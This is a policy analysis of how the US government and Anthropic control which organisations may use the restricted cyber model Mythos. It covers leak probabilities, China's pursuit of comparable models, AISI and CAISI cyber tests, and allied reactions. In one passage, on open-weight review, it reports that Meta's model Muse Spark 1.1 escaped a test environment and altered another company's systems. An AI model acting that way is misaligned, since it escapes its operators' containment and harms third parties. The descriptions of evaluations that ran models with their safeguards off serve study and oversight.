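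The case for secrecy is strong for the cyber tests and intelligence about particular companies, but weak for the general factors and the procedure. CFIUS and the agencies that apply the FOCI rules already publish the factors they consider while keeping sensitive evidence secret. The White House could do the same for partner lists, and could add a deadline for decisions and a way to request a second review. Publishing the factors and the procedure would not reveal how to pass the NSA's tests.

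Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the June order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Without those reports, outsiders will find it harder to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to justify a restricted list.

### What a developer has to do

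Morrison Foerster advised that the June order places no immediate legal obligations on developers. In practice, a developer with a powerful cyber model that wants to avoid a dispute like Anthropic's would be wise to take these steps:

1. Ask the government early whether the model is a covered frontier model.
2. Agree in writing on who in government may use the model, how they will protect it and what they may do with the results.
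3. Check each proposed partner's owners, Chinese operations and security, and decide what conditions to set.
4. Send officials the complete list before giving anyone access, and do the same for every later addition. Much of the anger over Glasswing concerned about 50 organisations whose access officials learned of late.
5. Ask for the reason behind each objection, and whether a condition would resolve it.
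6. Tell partners that the government may delay or end their access, and put this in their contracts. Morrison Foerster also advised customers to check how a government review could affect their own plans.

The fifth step matters most to a company like Varnholm, because the developer may be the only one who can argue its case. The developer could propose limiting access to a few named engineers and offer officials the logs. But it also wants a quick general release, which a long argument over one foreign customer could delay, and it would lose very little by dropping Varnholm from the list.

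## How widely to share access

Each organisation that joins a partner programme can repair more software, but it also adds a place from which the model's findings could leak. The White House and Anthropic first clashed over this in April 2026, more than a month before SK Telecom joined Project Glasswing.

### The expansion that the White House opposed

Anthropic wanted to offer Claude Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies and organisations, which would have expanded the programme from about 50 members to 120. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, by Lowenkron and Anderson, reports that an administration official told Bloomberg the same night that officials had told Anthropic they disagreed.

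White House officials opposed wider access to Mythos for two reasons, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They feared that more users would mean more misuse, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos. David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, and the capacity it had ordered from Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to arrive. None of the reported objections concerned foreign owners or China ties.

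In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Compute is not a constraint," and added that talks with the government about new members were continuing.

The Decoder wrote that the White House had "rejected" the plan, while the official cited by Bloomberg described a disagreement. Bloomberg's milder account fits later events better. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members, twice as many as it had proposed in April, and anonymous officials later said the government had approved 111 names. A real shortage of computing power would probably not have ended in five weeks, although Anthropic could have limited how much each member used.

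The security objection was prompted in part by a recent incident in which outsiders reached Mythos on its launch day, apparently with help from a contractor's employee. The incident was a good reason to question Anthropic's control of its suppliers, but it provided little evidence about whether 120 members would be less safe than 50. Politics may also have played a part. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) noted that the White House and Anthropic had only just begun to mend relations after the company refused to give the military unconditional use of its software.

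### What the figure of 100 million people measures

Anthropic made its fullest case for a larger programme in the June announcement, after the April dispute. It estimated that for most of the new members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It also reported that the first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months.

The 100 million figure measures how many people depend on an organisation's software. The members' totals can't be added together, because the same person may rely on a phone company, a bank and a hospital supplier that are all in the programme. If 100 of the 150 new members each had 100 million people depending on its software, the sum would be 10 billion, more than the world's population. The figure also doesn't measure how likely an attack is, how much it would harm each person, or how far access to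 Mythos would reduce the danger.

There is a strong argument for admitting organisations whose code is used everywhere, including foreign ones, because a flaw in a Korean or British product can harm Americans who use it. But Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the best cyber tools. Most of them will have a far smaller reach, so the case for including them has to rest on the harm to their own customers, or on the prospect that attackers will soon have similar models.

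### A simple model of leaks

Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, and a leak at one partner doesn't make a leak at another more likely. A leak means an outsider gets a partner's login or list of unpatched flaws. The 0.5% is invented, because no developer has published a real rate.

Each partner then has a 0.995 chance of getting through the year without a leak. The chance that all 50 do so is 0.995 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.78, which leaves a 22% chance of at least one leak. For *n* partners that each have a chance *p* of leaking, the formula is:

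chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Partners | Average number of leaks at 0.5% | Chance of at least one leak at 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 5% | 22% | 64% |
| 120 | 0.6 | 11% | 45% | 91% |
| 200 | 1 | 18% | 63% | 98% |

On these numbers, the expansion that the White House opposed would have raised the chance of a leak from 22% to 45%. But the risk per partner matters as much as the number of partners. A programme of 200 partners with a 0.1% risk each is slightly safer than one of 50 partners with a 0.5% risk each. A developer that cut each partner's risk to a fifth, for example through named users and separate networks, could therefore quadruple its list without making a leak more likely.

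The chance of at least one leak is the better measure of risk for stolen logins, since a single login may give a hostile government most of what it wants, so that a second adds little. Each partner's list of flaws covers different software, so every leaked list does new damage and the average number of leaks is the better guide. That average rises by 0.005 with each added partner, however many already have access.

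The model also leaves out leaks from the developer and its suppliers, which do not depend on the number of partners. If there is a 10% chance of such a leak, the chance of at least one leak from any source is 30% with 50 partners, 51% with 120 and 67% with 200. Cutting the list from 120 partners to 50 still lowers the risk, but no cut to the list can bring it below 10%.

### Unequal partners and shared weaknesses

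Real partners differ a great deal in how likely they are to leak. Suppose that 180 of 200 partners each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the other 20 each have a 4.1% chance. The average is still 0.5%, and the chance of at least one leak is still about 64%. Removing the 20 risky partners would cut that chance to 16%, while removing 20 at random would cut it only to about 60%.

This is the best argument for screening partners instead of limiting their number, but it holds only if reviewers can tell which partners are risky. If China ties are a good predictor of leaks, screening for them prevents far more leaks than shortening the list. Otherwise, the programme loses useful members and remains almost as likely to leak. The known incidents don't settle how well China ties predict leaks. Microsoft suspected Chinese members of its vulnerability-sharing programme, whereas the outsiders who reached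 Mythos had help from a contractor.

Partners may also share a weakness, such as the same login provider, security consultancy or cloud service, so that one break-in exposes them all. Suppose that half of each partner's 0.5% risk comes from a common login provider and half from the partner's own mistakes. With 200 partners, the chance of any leak falls from 63% to about 40%, because much of the risk now comes from a single event. But that event would expose all 200 partners at once, and the average number exposed in a year is still about one, so the lower chance of a leak doesn't mean that the programme has become safer.

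To address the risk from a provider that partners share, the developer would have to examine that provider or require partners to use different ones. Shortening the list of partners would not make the provider more secure, and neither would asking partners about their owners.

### Weighing leaks against repairs

A developer has to count the repairs that access makes possible as well as the leaks, because counting only leaks would rule out every applicant. Suppose a power company has a 2% chance of a major attack this year, and using the model to find and fix its security flaws would halve that chance. Suppose also that giving the company access causes 0.005 leaks on average. Access would prevent 0.01 major attacks on average, so it would do more good than harm if the average leak led to fewer than two attacks of the same size.

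The case for sharing access depends on the partner. A company that makes control software for 50 utilities protects all of them when it fixes a flaw, so it would be worth admitting even if a leak were much more damaging. Admitting a company that runs the same software but can't change it adds less, because the maker's patch would reach it anyway. A company that finds flaws faster than it can repair them may even be worse off with access, since its growing list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to attackers.

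Anthropic has said that the bottleneck is checking, reporting and patching flaws. Adding partners therefore helps most when they have their own engineers fix their own code, and least when they send more reports to the volunteers who maintain open-source projects.

The danger from a leaked login also shrinks as other models catch up. Once anyone can download a model as good as Mythos, a stolen Mythos account is worth little to a government, though a list of unpatched flaws stays useful until someone fixes them. So how long to keep the access list short depends heavily on how far behind competing models are.

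### China's reported request for Mythos

A representative of a Chinese think-tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, and the officials refused. The exchange took place at an unofficial dialogue hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises the New York Times. The request alarmed the White House National Security Council, and US officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

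That is the officials' inference, and asking takes little effort, so the episode alone is weak evidence of how much China wanted the model. Reuters found better evidence in July. People familiar with the Chinese government's thinking said it was deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, has said publicly that the country needs its own Mythos. Chinese officials and executives evidently believe they lack something important.

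### Kimi K3 and the American lead

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the model's weights on 27 July. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one website-building test, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American advantage gone. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted.

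The British and American government testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, examined those abilities and found a much larger gap. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, models had to write working exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

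In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all the steps in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. The network had no defenders and a deliberately planted route through it, so this shows that K3 can break into small, poorly protected companies once someone has given it a way in.

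The centres tested American models with their safeguards switched off, so the results compare the models' capabilities. Ordinary customers of those models would have got less help. The centres also based K3's overall cyber score on the browser test alone, which makes that score less certain than the others.

Estimates of the Chinese lag vary mainly because people measured different things. AISI, the British institute, compared earlier Chinese models with closed American ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, gave a figure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, and Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, gave a lower one in the newsletter Interconnects. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's April finding.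 The newest estimate is in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | April | DeepSeek V4, general ability | About 8 months |
| Amodei, in Axios | May | China's most dangerous cyber abilities | 6 to 12 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
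| Lambert, in Interconnects | July | Kimi K3, general ability | 3 to 5 months |
| McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations | July | China's general position | 6 to 8 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

McGuire also read the joint assessment as putting K3 about six months behind in cyber ability, though the assessment gives no figure in months.

The general lag is shrinking, and AISI found that the lag in cyber ability, which it had measured at six to 10 months for most of 2025, is shrinking too. But AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution suggests that open models had not done so by July.

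Raschka's figure of 93 days understates how far ahead the restricted models are, because he looks for the first publicly available closed model that matched an open model's score, which excludes models on a restricted list. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Anyone can now download a model with better general ability than the one the US government barred foreigners from using in June. A general index cannot show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can also write exploits as well as Mythos 5.

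### How much a partner list keeps from China

Judging by the July tests, keeping Mythos from China denied it reliable help with the most severe exploits, but China could still attack weak targets without the model. A well-funded intelligence service already employs people who can write severe exploits, but going without Mythos is still a real loss because the model would let them work faster and against more targets.

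The number of partners has had little effect on China's progress. None of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported went through a partner programme. According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American developers. He also cites K3's tendency to identify itself as Claude as evidence of distillation. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little and that Moonshot's own engineering explains most of K3's quality. On either account, turning away 70 partners would not have delayed K3, because Moonshot could use models on general sale.

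A short access list protects against the theft of abilities that are not yet on general sale. For that purpose, the gap in cyber abilities matters more than the gap in general abilities.

### Open-weight models outside the review

According to Axios, the White House's unpublished framework exempts open-weight models from review and states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. Press accounts describe the exemption differently. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) refers to models made by US companies, while *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (Fung) relays a Bloomberg report that officials had told American companies that Chinese models would also be exempt from testing. Both accounts are true if the framework excludes all open-weight models.

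The exemption changes little for Chinese developers, because the framework is voluntary and Moonshot was never likely to submit its models. The framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials have considered other tools for those models, including the Entity List and an order that would make American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted a Chinese model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could still help Chinese open-model companies.

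The greater effect is on American developers. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) cites Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. A newer version might still avoid review simply because Meta plans to publish the weights. MacCarthy wants the government to test open models and ban those that fail.

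The usual objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, because copies spread worldwide within minutes and anyone can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a few websites and run them on rented servers, both of which American law can reach. McGuire's account of K3 supports the point about servers, because the model is too large for a personal computer and needs a data centre with advanced chips, almost all of which are American-designed. But a foreign government, the kind of user partner screening is meant to stop, could still run K3 in its own data centre.

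If an open model reaches Mythos's level in writing exploits, checking a foreign carrier's shareholders before giving it access to a hosted model will do almost nothing to keep that ability from China. The checks would then protect only the partner's findings.

### The case for a lead of a few months

People can support restricting access even if they don't think the restriction will last. AISI argues that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without safeguards. Lambert, who supports open models, calls it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" for the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones match them.

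The benefit depends on how defenders use the time. Anthropic estimated that by late May, about 45 days after the launch, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. At that rate, patching the rest would have taken another nine months, longer than most estimates of the lead. The rate may well have improved, because some of those reports had only just arrived. Even so, a lead of three or four months would be too short for many maintainers.

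This strengthens the case for giving many trusted defenders access while the lead lasts. An organisation that has to wait six months for a place on the list may get the model at about the same time as its attackers get an equivalent. This also strengthens the case for paying people to write patches, which carries no risk of leaks.

Lambert doubts that the danger is as great as Anthropic has claimed. He believes publishing Mythos's weights in July would have done relatively minor harm, though he admits there is little public evidence on cyber abilities and expects that releasing later models' weights would do more. McGuire thinks the United States probably can't stop distillation completely and should instead cut Chinese developers off from American computing power, which they need for the parts of training they can't copy. If he is right, controls on chips protect the American lead better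 than controls on partners do.

### Allies shut out in June

Allied governments and companies lost access under the June export order, and Anthropic's foreign partners still could not use Mythos 5 when the order ended.

The European Union was among those still waiting for access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said on 1 July that he looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about getting the model through Glasswing. Press reports in early June had named ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as a new Glasswing member. Regnier's comment suggests that the EU had no working access to Mythos at the start of July, but it doesn't show whether ENISA had lost access or never received it. The EU did have access to OpenAI's specialised cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime.

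The United Arab Emirates wanted a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should take part in the process, so that countries apply similar standards and no country has them imposed on it. Because of American concerns about G42's links with China, the Emirati government has an obvious interest in helping write the standards by which officials will judge its companies.

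*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think-tank RUSI, argues that the order showed allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight, and that this will push them to build their own models or rely on open ones. A group that includes the British defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and the Commission has proposed a package of laws and funding for European technology. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

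Several of these efforts began before June, so the order may have strengthened them but did not cause them. The clearest case of a direct effect is South Korea, where officials cited the order when they called for domestic models. Announcing a national model is much easier than building one that can replace Mythos. Governments that can't build one may turn to Chinese open models, which no American official can switch off. That would be worse for Washington than giving access to a foreign carrier with a few employees in China.

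RUSI recommends shared standards for who gets access, when and on what terms. It contrasts the secret American threshold with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when European officials may demand access to a model. Shared standards would have helped SK Telecom and its home government learn what the objection was. But they would be slow to negotiate, perhaps too slow when a lead lasts a few months, and would force the United States to show allies some of the criteria it now keeps secret.

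### American AI for export

The administration kept some models from allies while trying to sell them others. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* describes the American AI Exports Program as officials planned it in October 2025. Groups of companies would propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers. The government would support the packages it accepted with federal loans, investment and faster export licences. Officials wanted to supply allies with American technology before Chinese companies could supply their own.

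Selling ordinary models while holding back the few that are best at attacking software is consistent in principle, but the June order also applied to Fable 5, a model on general sale of the kind that such a package would include. A government about to rely on American AI for its health service or tax office has to consider whether it could lose the model with 90 minutes' notice, and faster licences for the chips would not remove that risk.

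Allies have still kept signing agreements with Washington. In late June, while the order was in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things that AI depends on. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI developer Cohere said governments will "build around" the American technology they can't use. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so Bhadelia has a commercial reason to expect this.

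In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relayed a Financial Times report. The UAE joined what was probably the same declaration. The EconoTimes article mentions no promise of access to frontier models, but countries that agree on which China ties are dangerous would find it easier to accept one another's vetting of partners.

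Together, these agreements are evidence against the critics' strongest prediction, that restricting models would drive allies away. They are weaker evidence that restriction has no drawbacks, because a government may sign since it needs American chips now and still spend the next five years reducing its dependence on them.

### China's controls on its own models

China is also considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. Over about a month up to early July, its commerce ministry discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others, Reuters reported in The Straits Times. The limits could cover both closed and open models, though perhaps only future ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups. In May, a group of legal experts had proposed that China keep its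 most sensitive models from public release or limit them to domestic use.

In mid-July President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI and to spreading it around the world, as Interconnects noted. Moonshot published K3's weights later that month. This commitment can coexist with restrictions on some models if Beijing wants most models to spread and a few to stay at home, which is roughly the American position as well.

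On 16 October China proposed export controls on a list of AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover running a restricted model on machines abroad, but would exempt foreigners' access to it through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

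China's draft is nearly the reverse of American practice. In June the United States barred foreigners from hosted access to two models, and it has since removed model weights from its control list and left open models out of its reviews. China would control the movement of models and leave hosted access unrestricted. The Chinese draft matches the difference in risk more closely, because a developer that hosts a model can monitor its users and cut them off. The draft would also let Chinese companies keep their foreign customers and any data those customers send them.

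The proposal has not yet stopped Chinese companies from publishing strong models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared. If a later version of the proposal did stop such releases, allies without access to Mythos would lose their main alternative, and American officials could restrict hosted models with less fear that foreign customers would download a Chinese model instead.

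### The points in dispute

Anthropic and the White House both accept that some organisations should get access to restricted models before the public does. They and their critics disagree about how many organisations should get early access, how soon, and who should decide, and those disagreements depend on a few questions of fact.

| Question | Argument for a short list | Argument for wider access | Evidence so far |
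|---|---|---|---|
| Do more partners mean more leaks? | Each one adds some risk | Careful choice and conditions matter more than numbers | No published leak rate; the known breach of Mythos involved a contractor |
| Do more partners mean more repairs? | Patching already lags behind discovery | Owners can fix their own code | Over 10,000 flaws found by the first members, but slow patching of open-source software |
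| Does restriction hold China back? | Chinese models were far behind at writing exploits in July | Open models are catching up without access to Mythos | K3 achieved the most severe exploit for none of 41 flaws; the general gap is down to about three months |
| Will allies turn elsewhere? | They still sign agreements with Washington | They are paying for alternatives | Pax Silica and the November pact on one side, national model projects on the other |

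Developers could answer the first two questions with records they already hold. Anthropic knows how many accounts it has closed for misuse at partner organisations, and could ask members how many of the flaws they found have been fixed, and how quickly. Publishing totals would not identify any partner. If the members who joined in June patch most of what they find, the case for adding more members is strong even with a moderate leak rate. If they mostly add to a backlog of unfixed flaws, adding more members increases the risk and provides little extra protection.

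Answering the question about China requires repeating the July cyber tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro and its successors. If those models did well, partner screening would still be useful, but its purpose would change from keeping the restricted model away from China to keeping unpatched flaws secret. Officials would then have more reason to ask how a foreign partner handles its findings, and less reason to object to the partner using the model at all.
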